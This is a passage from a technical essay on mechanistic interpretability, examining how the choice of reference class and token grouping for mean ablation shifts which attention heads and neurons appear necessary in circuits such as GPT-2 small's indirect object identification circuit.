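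For such a neuron, let $m$ be the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement the model is judging. Ahmad and colleagues convert any replacement value $v$ into a "dose",

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value.

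If a fraction $q$ of the reference class has the same truth value as the statement under test, mean ablation gives an average dose of $2q - 1$. A balanced class gives 0. If 80% of the class is true, the average dose is 0.6 on true statements, so the ablation leaves most of the signal in place. On false statements it is −0.6, which pushes the neuron past the midpoint towards its value for true statements. A researcher using this class would find that the neuron mattered more for judging false statements, but only because the class contained more true statements than false ones.

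Even a balanced class gives a dose of 0 only on average. When a neuron's activations on the two partners are close together, dividing by a small $\Delta$ produces a large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues observed doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a balanced class gives a dose near 1 on half the draws, which leaves the signal roughly as it was, and a dose near −1 on the other half, which reverses it. Resampling from general text gives an average dose that depends on the neuron's mean there, which may lie outside the range between its activations on the two partners.

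They also show that a constant replacement can't preserve the distinction between true and false statements. Later components get the same value for both, so a component that reads the neuron linearly receives only a common shift. In their experiments, later components responded almost linearly between −1 and 1. Straight lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at held-out doses, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response levelled off. The result comes from a preprint about a task with two answers, but within that range it supports using simple addition to reason about ablation.

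### Two heads and three reference classes

An invented example shows how the shift can reverse a ranking. Suppose the logit difference on indirect object identification depends on two heads. Head A adds 3 if a name has been repeated. Head B adds 4 if a name is due next. (For B to affect the logit difference, it must favour the right name over the wrong one.)

Both conditions hold in every task prompt, so the intact model has a logit difference of 7. In the counterfactual prompts, a name is due next but no name has been repeated. Suppose that in general text a name has been repeated in 10% of cases and is due next in 5%. Head A's mean over general text is then $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, and head B's is $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$. Ablating a head lowers the logit difference by the head's output on the task prompts minus the replacement.

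| Replacement | A's output | B's output | Cost of ablating A | Cost of ablating B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task mean | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| General-text mean | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

With the task mean, neither head seems to matter, although together they produce the whole logit difference. With the counterfactual mean, only A is necessary. With the general-text mean, both are necessary, and B matters more. Neither head's output varies across the task prompts, so the variance term is always zero and every difference in the table comes from the shift.

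The order can also change as the reference class changes gradually. Suppose a share $p$ of the reference class is general text and the rest is counterfactual prompts. Ablating A then has an effect of $3 - 0.3p$, and ablating B has an effect of $3.8p$. A ranks first when $p$ is below about 0.73 and B ranks first when it is above, although the model is the same in both cases.

All of these figures are correct, as all of Venn's figures for John Smith could be, but they describe different comparisons. The counterfactual mean compares the task prompts with prompts in which a name is due but the sentence doesn't determine which one. The general-text mean compares them with prompts in which a name usually isn't due. Miller and colleagues make a similar distinction for real circuits. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean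 ablation for those who want only the mechanism that picks the right one. Their advice assumes a mean over a class where a name is always due, as in the three-name prompts. In the example, the general-text mean gives B nearly the same importance as zero ablation.

### A model with a known algorithm

For a trained model, nobody has an independent list of the components that a circuit should contain. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by using Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One of their programs, X-Proportion, outputs the share of characters so far that are "x" at each position. Given y, x, z, x, w, it should return 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

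The compiled model has two layers with one attention head each. It doesn't use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP, so the relevant parts are the input, the first MLP, the second layer's head and the output. The dispute concerns one edge, the direct connection from the input to that head. Miller and colleagues inspected the program and found that the model uses this edge only to get each token's position.

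The third token is third in every sequence, so the positional information at a given position is the same across inputs. Resampling the edge's activation from the same position in another sequence preserved this information, and the original activation wasn't necessary. Zero ablation destroys the positional information, which makes the edge necessary. In the earlier sum, $\mu$ contains everything the model uses from this edge.

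This disagreement had affected an earlier benchmark. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, included the edge in the correct circuit, as zero ablation requires. They then used the benchmark to compare three algorithms that search for circuits automatically:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and discarding the edge if the loss barely rises.
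- Subnetwork Probing learns which components it can ablate while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.
- Head Importance Scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component.

All three used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered the supposedly correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues rescored them against the circuit that resample ablation requires, all three recovered it perfectly, both for X-Proportion and for a second compiled program, which reverses lists.

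Besides matching the ablations, Miller and colleagues changed Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring to select edges. The original versions selected whole components and then included every edge between them, which could make a perfect score impossible. Their improvement might therefore come partly from the finer selection. ACDC already worked on edges, so its result is cleaner evidence for the effect of matching the ablations. Conversely, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered their own circuits perfectly when it used zeros. The same algorithm could therefore return two different circuits for the same model, each correct for its kind of ablation.

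Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a correct circuit until someone decides whether determining the position is part of the task. The experiment makes a strong case for this because the program shows exactly what the edge is for. However, it uses a tiny compiled model and compares zeros with a reference class, not two reference classes with each other. The same reasoning applies to that comparison, because if the replacement came from random positions, the positional information would vary and the ablation would remove it.

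Circuits in trained models can also depend heavily on the ablation used to find them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of fine-tuning that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, used activations from counterfactual prompts to find circuits for completing Python documentation. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to zero accuracy, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The mean may remove details of the individual prompt that a counterfactual prompt preserves, or the averages may be unusual inputs for later components. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and neither explains why one model was barely affected.

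*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits in Pythia models performed slightly better on the range of inputs from which researchers had extracted them than on other ranges. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage depends on the resampled activations and doesn't show that the models use specialised circuits for different inputs. The zero-ablation result is weak support on its own, because accuracy also collapsed in the larger models and left little room for any advantage to appear.

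## Averaging over general text, task prompts or counterfactual prompts

Researchers have computed mean activations from three kinds of input: general text, the task prompts themselves, and counterfactual prompts. Let $G$ be a sample of general text, such as the model's training data. As before, $D$ is the distribution of task prompts and $\pi(x)$ is the counterfactual prompt for $x$. The three means for a component $A$ are

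$$\mu_G = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim G}[A(X)], \qquad \mu_D = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}[A(X)], \qquad \mu_C = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}[A(\pi(X))].$$

Each mean is a constant, so the means differ only in their shift from the component's average on the task prompts. This shift is zero for $\mu_D$.

| Mean over | What the replacement keeps | What the ablation tests |
|---|---|---|
| General text | whatever is common to most text | whether the component does something on this task that it doesn't do in text on average |
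| Task prompts | whatever all the task prompts share | whether the component carries information that distinguishes one task prompt from another |
| Counterfactual prompts | whatever all the counterfactual prompts share | whether the component carries the information that the researcher changed or removed |

General text and task prompts are separate reference classes only because language models train on all kinds of text, while researchers study one behaviour at a time. Researchers test an image classifier on the same kind of images it was trained on, so its mean activation over the training set is also a task mean.

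### General text

Li and Janson cite Ghorbani and Zou (2020) as an example of averaging over the training distribution, and Li, Davies and Nadeau also average over it in *Circuit Breaking*. This is practical because one mean per component can be used for every task, and nobody has to design prompts for it. Li and Janson think researchers will eventually want to test much broader claims than they do now, such as that some components play no part in keeping sentences grammatical. It is hard to see what the counterfactual prompts for such a claim would be. They use this point to argue for optimal ablation, but a general-text mean doesn't need specially designed prompts either.

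The drawback is that a general-text mean removes the context of the task along with the information that solves it. In the running example, the context is an English story that has named two people and is likely to give a name next. Most general text lacks this combination, so $\mu_G$ contains little of it. A component that detects that a name is due will therefore look necessary, and one that detects English may too, even though neither helps the model choose "Mary" over "John".

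The number of such components on the final list also depends on the score. Ablating a component that favours both names equally leaves the logit difference unchanged but affects Li and Janson's score, the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary are from the original ones. So combining a general-text mean with a whole-vocabulary loss is likely to produce a long list of components, many of which have little to do with identifying the indirect object.

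Averaging over general text also risks spoofing, because one component's output reflects average text while the rest of the model processes a sentence about John and Mary. An average over prose, computer code and lists may not resemble the component's output on any of them.

Averaging over a very broad class of text doesn't avoid the reference class problem either, because someone still has to choose what to include. Suppose a head outputs 4 on English prose and 0 on code, and the task prompts are all prose. If the general text is 90% prose and 10% code, the head's mean output is 3.6, and mean ablation changes its output on the task prompts by 0.4. If half of the text is code, the mean is 2 and the change is 2. Assuming later components respond linearly, the head looks five times as important in the second case, even though only the share of code in the sample has changed.

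### Task prompts

Li and Janson average over the task prompts, as do Arora and colleagues. A task mean causes no shift, so it can't detect a signal that is the same in every prompt. Suppose a component outputs the same vector $c$ on every task prompt. Then

$$\mu_D = c, \qquad M_A(x, \mu_D) = M_A(x, A(x)) = M(x),$$

so the ablation changes nothing and the loss gap is exactly zero, however much the model depends on $c$.

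Optimal ablation has the same limitation. Li and Janson prove that its loss gap is never larger than that of any other total ablation, so its gap must be zero whenever the gap under the task mean is zero. Optimal ablation does not rely on a typical value, but it still depends on a set of inputs.

The heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are an example of how this could happen. The "duplicate token" heads are active at the second "John", where they attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. A group of later heads uses this signal to stop the name movers from attending to "John", so they attend to "Mary" instead.

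Suppose every prompt in a template puts the repeated name first, as the running example does. The first "John" is the second word of the sentence, so the duplicate token heads point to the second word on every prompt from that template. If we replace their output with its average over those prompts, the average still points to the second word. The model still does not predict "John", so the heads look unnecessary.

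If half of the prompts put the repeated name second instead, the average mixes the signals for the two positions. It still indicates that a name has been repeated but not which one, so ablating the heads could now substantially hurt task performance. A researcher can therefore change which heads look necessary by generating the prompts differently, without changing the model or the ablation code.

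The same leak affects tests of sufficiency. Suppose a proposed circuit has no heads that detect repetition, and it is tested by replacing everything outside it with task means. In the template with a fixed name order, the replacements supply the missing pointer, so the circuit scores well even though nothing in it could have found the repeated name. Running both tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a task mean can make a component look unnecessary in one test and make a circuit without that component look complete in the other.

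Using the task mean takes the features shared across the task prompts as given, which is reasonable if the question is how the model tells one prompt from another. It misleads a researcher who reads a loss gap of zero as evidence that the component does nothing for the task.

### Counterfactual prompts

Wang and colleagues also wanted to remove the shared signal, so they averaged over the three-name prompts. In those prompts, the duplicate token heads have no earlier copy of a name to attend to, so the average lacks that signal but keeps the grammar of the template.

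Ablating with a counterfactual mean tests something narrower than ablating with a general-text mean, and researchers choose what to test by choosing what to change in the prompts. It is hard to change only one thing. The three-name prompts have no repeated name, but they also mention three people instead of two. A head whose activation depends on the number of people in a sentence would have a different average on these prompts, so it could look necessary for that reason.

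The definition of counterfactual prompts also covers two kinds that behave very differently once we average them. The three-name prompts remove the information that the task needs, so that there is no right answer. Other counterfactual prompts change the information and produce a different right answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the 2026 study of whether circuits are consistent and specific to their tasks, uses prompts of this second kind for all six of its tasks:

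- For addition, it pairs each problem with another one chosen at random from the same batch.
- For indirect object identification, it swaps the two names, so that the other name becomes the answer.
- For true-or-false logic problems, it changes one element so that the truth value flips.
- For the three multiple-choice tasks, it reorders the options, so that the right answer has a different letter.

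Every one of these changes produces another valid problem of the same type. This works well for counterfactual ablation, where each prompt has its own partner and the replacement comes from a prompt with a different answer. Averaging throws the pairing away. If the counterfactual prompts have the same distribution as the task prompts, then

$$\mu_C = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}[A(\pi(X))] = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}[A(X)] = \mu_D,$$

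and the counterfactual mean is just the task mean under another name. This is clearest for addition, where the counterfactual prompts are the same kind of problems in a different order. For indirect object identification, a name still repeats in every prompt after the swap, so a mean over the swapped prompts keeps the signal that Wang and colleagues wanted to remove.

A mean over counterfactual prompts does not always remove the intended information. Li and Janson also study a task in which the model completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Following earlier work, they change the last two digits of the starting year to 01, so that any later year is a valid ending. But every counterfactual prompt then contains "01", so the mean over these prompts still specifies a particular early year instead of leaving the year unspecified. A mean over the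 task prompts might be more neutral, because it averages over many different starting years.

Li and Janson object more generally that constructing counterfactual prompts is subjective and takes ingenuity for each new task. Studying the word "not", for example, requires comparing sentences of different lengths. They also think the prompts are hardest to construct for the broad behaviours that matter most. This seems right, and it means that counterfactual prompts can be used for the fewest questions, even though they give the most precise answers.

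### Moving the mean on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson's comparison on indirect object identification includes both a task mean and a counterfactual mean, so it comes closest to changing only the reference class. The table gives their full results for the model's 156 heads and MLP layers.

| | Zero | Task mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |
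| Correlation of log loss gaps with counterfactual ablation | 0.626 | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.847 | 0.908 | 1 |
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal ablation's loss gap as a share of this method's (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |

Averaging over counterfactual prompts instead of task prompts made little difference. The rank correlation rose from 0.825 to 0.833 and the average loss gap rose by about 2%. Replacing zeros with either mean made a much larger difference. On the face of it, a researcher should worry about using zeros but not much about the reference class.

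I don't think the comparison supports that conclusion, because the two classes may have been almost the same.

The main text says that random distinct names replaced the originals in the counterfactual prompts. But in an example in the appendix, a sentence about Alice and Bob in which Alice acts again becomes one about Charlie and David in which Charlie acts again, so a name still repeats. If most of the counterfactual prompts were like this example, they had the same distribution as the task prompts, and the two means differed only through sampling. If they were instead like Wang and colleagues' three-name prompts, the distributions differed, and the comparison did test whether the choice between them matters.

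Even a real test could miss large changes in a few heads, and those might be the heads the researcher was looking for. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads fall into seven groups, and only some of these groups detect repetition, so there is no particular reason to expect most of the 156 components to move in the ranking. If changing the reference class moved three heads down by 100 places each, and the components they passed each moved up by at most three, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings would still be about 0.95.

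Nor do two similar correlations with counterfactual ablation imply that the two means agree with each other. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two correlations, the correlation between the two means' rankings can be as low as

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)},$$

which is about 0.37 for 0.825 and 0.833. The true figure is probably much higher, since both methods use constants and run on the same prompts, but the two summary correlations don't guarantee it.

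For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation is 88.9% of the gap under counterfactual ablation, so the two methods nearly agree. But the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under optimal ablation. A minority of components must account for most of that difference, and they likely include the components that matter most for the task.

### Zero and mean ablation in newer models

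More recent studies have compared zero ablation with mean ablation on larger models. Because they change the kind of replacement rather than just the reference class, they provide only indirect evidence about which class to choose.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main experiments with mean ablation on five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. It ablated the circuit for each of its six tasks and measured the drop in accuracy on that task and on each of the other five. The means came from the counterfactual prompts of the task being tested. It selected the circuits with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the correlation between the drops under zero and mean ablation was 0.97 for both methods. For circuits made of single neurons, it was 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP, rising to between 0.91 and 0.98 for stricter definitions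 of the circuit.

The high correlation for heads and MLP layers is less reassuring than it seems, at least for EAP-IG. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuits for single prompts contain, on average, at least 20 of the model's 26 MLP layers. Replacing that many layers with constants stops most of the model from responding to the input, which would probably ruin its accuracy whatever the constants were. RelP's circuits in the same model have a much larger share of heads, so this explanation accounts less well for its equally high correlation. The replacement value could matter much more in a test that removes one head at a time.

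Effect sizes can differ even when the correlation is high. The study measures a circuit's specificity as the damage that ablating it does to its own task, minus the average damage that ablating other tasks' circuits does to that task. For neuron circuits from EAP-IG, this gap averaged 29.4 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.1 with mean ablation. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 19.9 to 32.2.

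The reference class is one possible explanation, though the study doesn't test it. The means are taken over prompts from the task under test, so mean ablation preserves whatever a neuron contributes equally to every prompt in that task. Neurons from another task's circuit may contribute mostly in this constant way. If so, mean ablating that circuit would do less harm than zero ablating it, which would remove the constant contribution too, and the gap would widen. Averaging over general text instead would be a simple way to check.

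In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the two replacements using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They counted how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1% of units (single coordinates of the residual stream) whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and ablated them.

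In five of the seven models, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 for GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out that mean activations were within about 0.0001 of zero in the five models with high correlations, but often clearly different from zero in GPT-2 XL. The two methods therefore replaced activations with almost the same values in those five models, so their near-perfect agreement doesn't show that the models are insensitive to the choice of replacement.

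Their mean is also unusual. They describe it as the average over all units in all layers, taken at the last token of the grammatical sentences, which suggests that every ablated unit was set to the same number. They said they wanted to give each unit the value it typically takes on grammatical sentences, but a pooled average doesn't do this. If one unit is always near 5 and another is always near −5, pooling the two would give both a value near 0. The reference class here includes other components as well as other inputs, so the average needn't be typical of any of them.

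In the control experiment, ablating the selected units with zeros lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, and ablating random units lowered it by 1.68. With means, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82 points. The damage from the selected units hardly changed, but the gap between selected and random units fell from about 5.9 points to about 2.1. The evidence that the selected units matter especially for grammar is therefore much weaker under mean ablation, and the correlations alone don't show this. The larger drop for random units under mean ablation probably comes mostly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, since the two replacements were almost identical in the other five models.

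### A repeated-token feature in Gemma-2-2B

A small experiment from 2026 produced a much sharper disagreement. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler "features", on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded when a recent word or phrase appeared a second time. To find out which attention head drove it, the researcher built 2,000 test sequences. Each had a random beginning, two tokens A and B, a short gap, and then A again, so a model that copies patterns would predict B.

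The researcher ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time, first with zeros and then with each head's mean over the same test sequences, and recorded the change in the feature's activation.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 seems to be the main source of the feature. Under mean ablation, removing any of these four heads doesn't reduce it, and the researcher reports that removing any head in the layer changes it by at most about 14%. But the two methods agreed on head 6, whose ablation lowered a different feature, related to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both.

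The researcher argues that zero ablation can have large and unpredictable effects because no head output exactly zero during training. Replacing the head's output with its mean uses a more typical value and removes only the variation around it. On this account, the 57% drop is mostly an artefact and head 3 isn't really driving the feature.

The choice of reference class could also explain this result, though nobody appears to have tested this. Every test sequence contains a repeated token, and the feature responds to repetition. If head 3 signals repetition in much the same way on every sequence, its mean over those sequences still contains the signal. Mean ablation would then leave the feature active even if head 3 were its main source, just as a task mean can preserve the pointer from a duplicate token head.

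How plausible this is depends on which token positions the mean is taken over. For each head, the experiment's code writes one mean vector at every position. Averaging over whole sequences would heavily dilute the signal, because most positions come before the repetition, while averaging over final positions only would keep it at nearly full strength.

The experiment covers one model and one layer, and the researcher cautions that the effect sizes come from a single run. But the two explanations can be tested against each other with the matched control sequences that the researcher used to find the feature. If those controls contain no repeated token, one could average head 3's output over them and repeat the ablation, replacing the head's output with the new mean. If the feature then fell sharply, the original mean had been preserving the signal. If it barely moved, the drop under zero ablation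 was more likely an artefact of the zeros.

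## Averaging within the same token position or template

The interpretation of the Gemma result depends partly on which token positions each head's mean includes. A component produces an activation at every token of every prompt, so a reference class has to specify which tokens to group together as well as which prompts to use.

### Four ways to group tokens

Let $A_j(x)$ be a component's activation at the $j$-th token of prompt $x$. Even with a fixed set of prompts, a researcher could replace this activation with any of four averages.

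| Mean | Formula | Tokens in the average |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | $\mathbb{E}_{X,k}[A_k(X)]$ | every token of every prompt |
| Index | $\mathbb{E}_X[A_j(X)]$ | the $j$-th token of every prompt |
| Role | $\mathbb{E}_X[A_{r(X)}(X)]$ | the token that plays a given part in each prompt, such as the second mention of the subject |
| Template | $\mathbb{E}_X[A_j(X) \mid t(X) = t(x)]$ | the $j$-th token of prompts from the same template as $x$ |

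Here $r(X)$ is the place where the role occurs in prompt $X$, and $t(X)$ is the template of $X$. If all prompts have the same length and structure, the index, role and template means are identical. They differ as soon as one sentence has an extra token near the start, as in these openings from two of Wang and colleagues' templates:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Then | , | Anna | and | Tom | went |
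| Second sentence | After | Anna | and | Tom | went | to |

The fifth token is a name in the first sentence and a verb in the second. Suppose a head outputs 4 at names and 0 at verbs. Its index mean at the fifth token is 2, a value it never produces. Ablating the head with this mean halves its output at "Tom" in the first sentence and adds a false signal at "went" in the second. The role means are 4 for the name and 0 for the verb, so ablating with them leaves the head's output unchanged.

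In the full set of 15 templates, the same position often holds different kinds of tokens. If we count every word and punctuation mark as one token, the fifth token is a name in nine templates and a verb in the other six. One of those nine begins "After the lunch," so its fifth token is the first name in the sentence. In the other eight, the fifth token is the second name.

### One mean per template

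Wang and colleagues avoided this mixing by averaging within each template, which kept grammatical information constant. Their grammatical argument for template means seems sound, but they don't report results for averaging across templates, so it is unclear how much the choice changes the results. Recomputing the circuit's faithfulness with index means could show this.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues studied the heads that stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of the name. The logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. For these heads, the distance between the mentions seems to matter and the index doesn't, so grouping their activations by index sorts them by something that later components don't use. This evidence is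 indirect, because the experiment used activations from individual sentences, not averages, and it covered only one group of heads.

Averaging within a template leaves fewer prompts for each mean, a problem Venn would have recognised, since narrower classes contain fewer cases. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues had about seven prompts per template for each mean. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit's measured faithfulness rose steadily as they included more three-name prompts in the average. Unlike Venn's insurer, a researcher with templates can produce more cases with very little effort, so small samples are a reason to generate more prompts rather than merge the templates.

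Role means would allow pooling across all 15 templates. As Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out, Wang and colleagues had identified by hand five roles that every template shares:

- the indirect object ("Mary" in the running example)
- the first mention of the subject ("John")
- the token after that first mention
- the second mention of the subject
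- the last token of the prompt

These roles are enough to describe the circuit, but they are defined by what the heads do and don't always match the grammar. In "When John and Mary went to the store", the token after the first "John" is "and". If the names swap places, it is "went". Wang and colleagues used both orders, so a mean for this role would mix conjunctions with verbs. Template means prevent this mixing because "and" and "went" have different indices. A researcher who wants role means must decide whether to define roles by the grammar or by the proposed mechanism.

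### When prompts differ in length

Li and Janson used a separate mean for each token index before the shortest prompt's last position and a single pooled mean from that position onward. This keeps a long prompt from supplying its own replacement values. The most important position is the last token, where the name movers are active. It always falls in the pooled region because every prompt is at least as long as the shortest one.

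In Wang and colleagues' templates, for example, prompts run from 14 to 20 tokens on the count used above. The longest is "Then, Anna and Tom were thinking about going to the store. Anna wanted to give a book to". Its fourteenth token is the second "Anna", so Li and Janson's rule would give the same replacement to the repeated name, the final "to" and every token between them. A name mover's mean output at the last token would then be mixed with its outputs at verbs, articles and objects.

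Resample ablation has the same difficulty, because the two prompts may have different lengths and must be aligned. If the other prompt is longer, Li and Janson use as many tokens from its beginning as they need, which aligns the beginnings of the two prompts. If it is shorter, they add padding tokens on its left until the lengths match, which aligns the ends. The final "to" of a prompt may therefore receive an activation from the middle of another prompt on one draw and from a final "to" on the next. They tried other alignments before choosing this one.

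"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" uses one constant per component at all token positions when it applies optimal ablation in its circuit discovery experiments. The aim was to show that optimal ablation could outperform position-specific versions of the other methods even without information about position. This doesn't imply that a mean over all positions would do well, because the constant was chosen to minimise the loss rather than computed as an average.

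Some inputs share no structure, so the same token position can play a different role in each one. The tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* include multiple-choice questions from the ARC benchmarks, where the twentieth token might be anything. The easiest fallback is to average over all positions, but this discards everything that distinguishes one place in a question from another, such as whether a token is part of an answer option or comes just before the model's answer.

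### Finding shared roles automatically

Haklay and colleagues developed a way to find shared roles without analysing each task by hand. They were trying to improve automatic circuit discovery, which usually gives each connection between components one score for the whole prompt. They approximate the importance of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v \mathcal{S}(x),$$

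where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the task prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on a counterfactual prompt, and the gradient measures how sensitive the task score $\mathcal{S}$ is to the input of $v$. The formula estimates the effect of replacing one value with the other without running the model again for every connection.

Summing these scores across positions causes two errors. A connection that scores +5 at one token and −5 at another totals zero, although it matters at both. A connection that scores 1 at each of 15 tokens gets a higher total than one that scores 10 at a single token.

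Haklay and colleagues measured the first error on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by ranking the connections twice, once with scores that could cancel across positions and once with absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed in 17.1% of their members, compared with 3.9% for lists made with a single ranking method on different subsets of the data. A similar comparison for the second error gave 17.5% and 3.6%.

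They therefore score each connection separately at each position. This includes connections between positions, because an attention head at one token reads from earlier ones. For these, they estimate what the head would output if only one of its inputs came from the counterfactual prompt, and multiply the resulting change in output by the gradient.

Position-specific scores are only useful if a researcher can combine them across prompts, which requires the prompts to be aligned. Prompts in the year-completion task from the previous section are aligned because they all have the same number of tokens and each index has the same meaning in every prompt. For other tasks, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. For example, the word "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" might form a span labelled "subject", and the two words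 "Black Plague" would form the span with that label in another prompt.

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads three groups of five prompts, proposes a schema for each group, and merges the three proposals into one.
2. It then assigns every token in the sampled prompts to a span. If this fails on 20% or more of them, the process starts again.
3. Once there is a schema, Haklay and colleagues score the connections between individual tokens in each prompt. They add up the scores of all connections that link the same two spans and average the totals over prompts.
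4. They build a circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring connection that leads into what they have already included.
5. To test the circuit, they translate its spans back into the tokens of each prompt and ablate every connection outside it.

In symbols, the third step is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e'),$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $e$ is a connection between two spans and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level connections that it stands for in prompt $x$.

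A schema based only on the text can miss distinctions that the studied model uses. On the year task, the language model's schema put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the human schema separated the century from the last two digits. Only the last two digits determine which endings are valid. Small circuits built from the four-digit span were less faithful. Haklay and colleagues then gave the language model a list of the tokens to which the studied model's score was most sensitive, and it split the year as the human schema did. The right grouping of tokens may therefore depend on the studied model as well as the text.

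The resulting circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness by how often the circuit's top prediction matched the full model's, and they mostly report it as curves against circuit size for GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on three tasks. On the year task, they report "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" for similar faithfulness. Some of this saving comes from how the two kinds of circuit are defined, since a circuit that ignores position must include a connection at every position even if it is needed at only one.

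Their experiments compare ways of choosing connections. The results show that components function differently at different positions, which is a reason to average those positions separately. But nobody used the schemas to compare averaging by role with averaging by token index. That comparison would also require deciding how to handle spans of different lengths. Adding the scores for "Black" and "Plague" makes sense, but a mean activation for the "subject" span could use both tokens or only the last one.

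The method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore split the indirect object prompts into two datasets, according to which name came first. They could have used one dataset by putting both names into a single kind of span, but this would have mixed their signals. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the mixing would matter. They replaced the outputs of the heads that suppress attention to the repeated name with outputs from a sentence in which the first two names were swapped. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, which favours the wrong name.

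### Where to average and where to ablate

Choosing which tokens to average is separate from choosing where to insert the result. A researcher can ablate a head at a single token using a mean over all positions, or at every token using a different mean for each.

Suppose that on every task prompt, a head outputs 15 at the second mention of the subject and 0 at the other 14 tokens. Its mean over all positions is 1, while its role mean is 15 at the second mention and 0 elsewhere.

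| | Ablate at the second mention only | Ablate at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Role mean | no change | no change |
| All-positions mean | output falls from 15 to 1 | output falls from 15 to 1 there and rises from 0 to 1 at the other 14 tokens |

It makes no difference where we ablate this head if we replace its output with its mean for each token role, but if we use the mean over all positions, ablating everywhere also adds a weak false signal at tokens where the head was inactive.

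Researchers also disagree about where to ablate. Of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared, three ablated at specific tokens and three at all tokens. The seventh ablated at specific tokens to find its circuit and at all tokens to evaluate it.

Miller and colleagues tested this choice on Wang and colleagues' circuit and found that ablating at every token position consistently gave lower faithfulness than ablating only at the positions the circuit specifies. Two researchers could therefore use the same replacement values and still disagree about how good a circuit is. The result isn't evidence for or against any of the four means, because Miller and colleagues varied where they ablated and not which tokens they averaged together.

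The higher score isn't necessarily better. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, and did so at the specified tokens, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They find this worrying because this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. They advise testing a circuit at particular positions if it is defined that way. This seems right, because defining a circuit by position involves a claim about what each head does at each token, and a test that ignores position can't check that claim.

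### Whether to include the first token

The first token is a useful test case because it may differ from all the others. Li and Janson begin every prompt with the same padding token. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the rest of the prompt can't affect the padding token, and each component's activation there is the same on every input.

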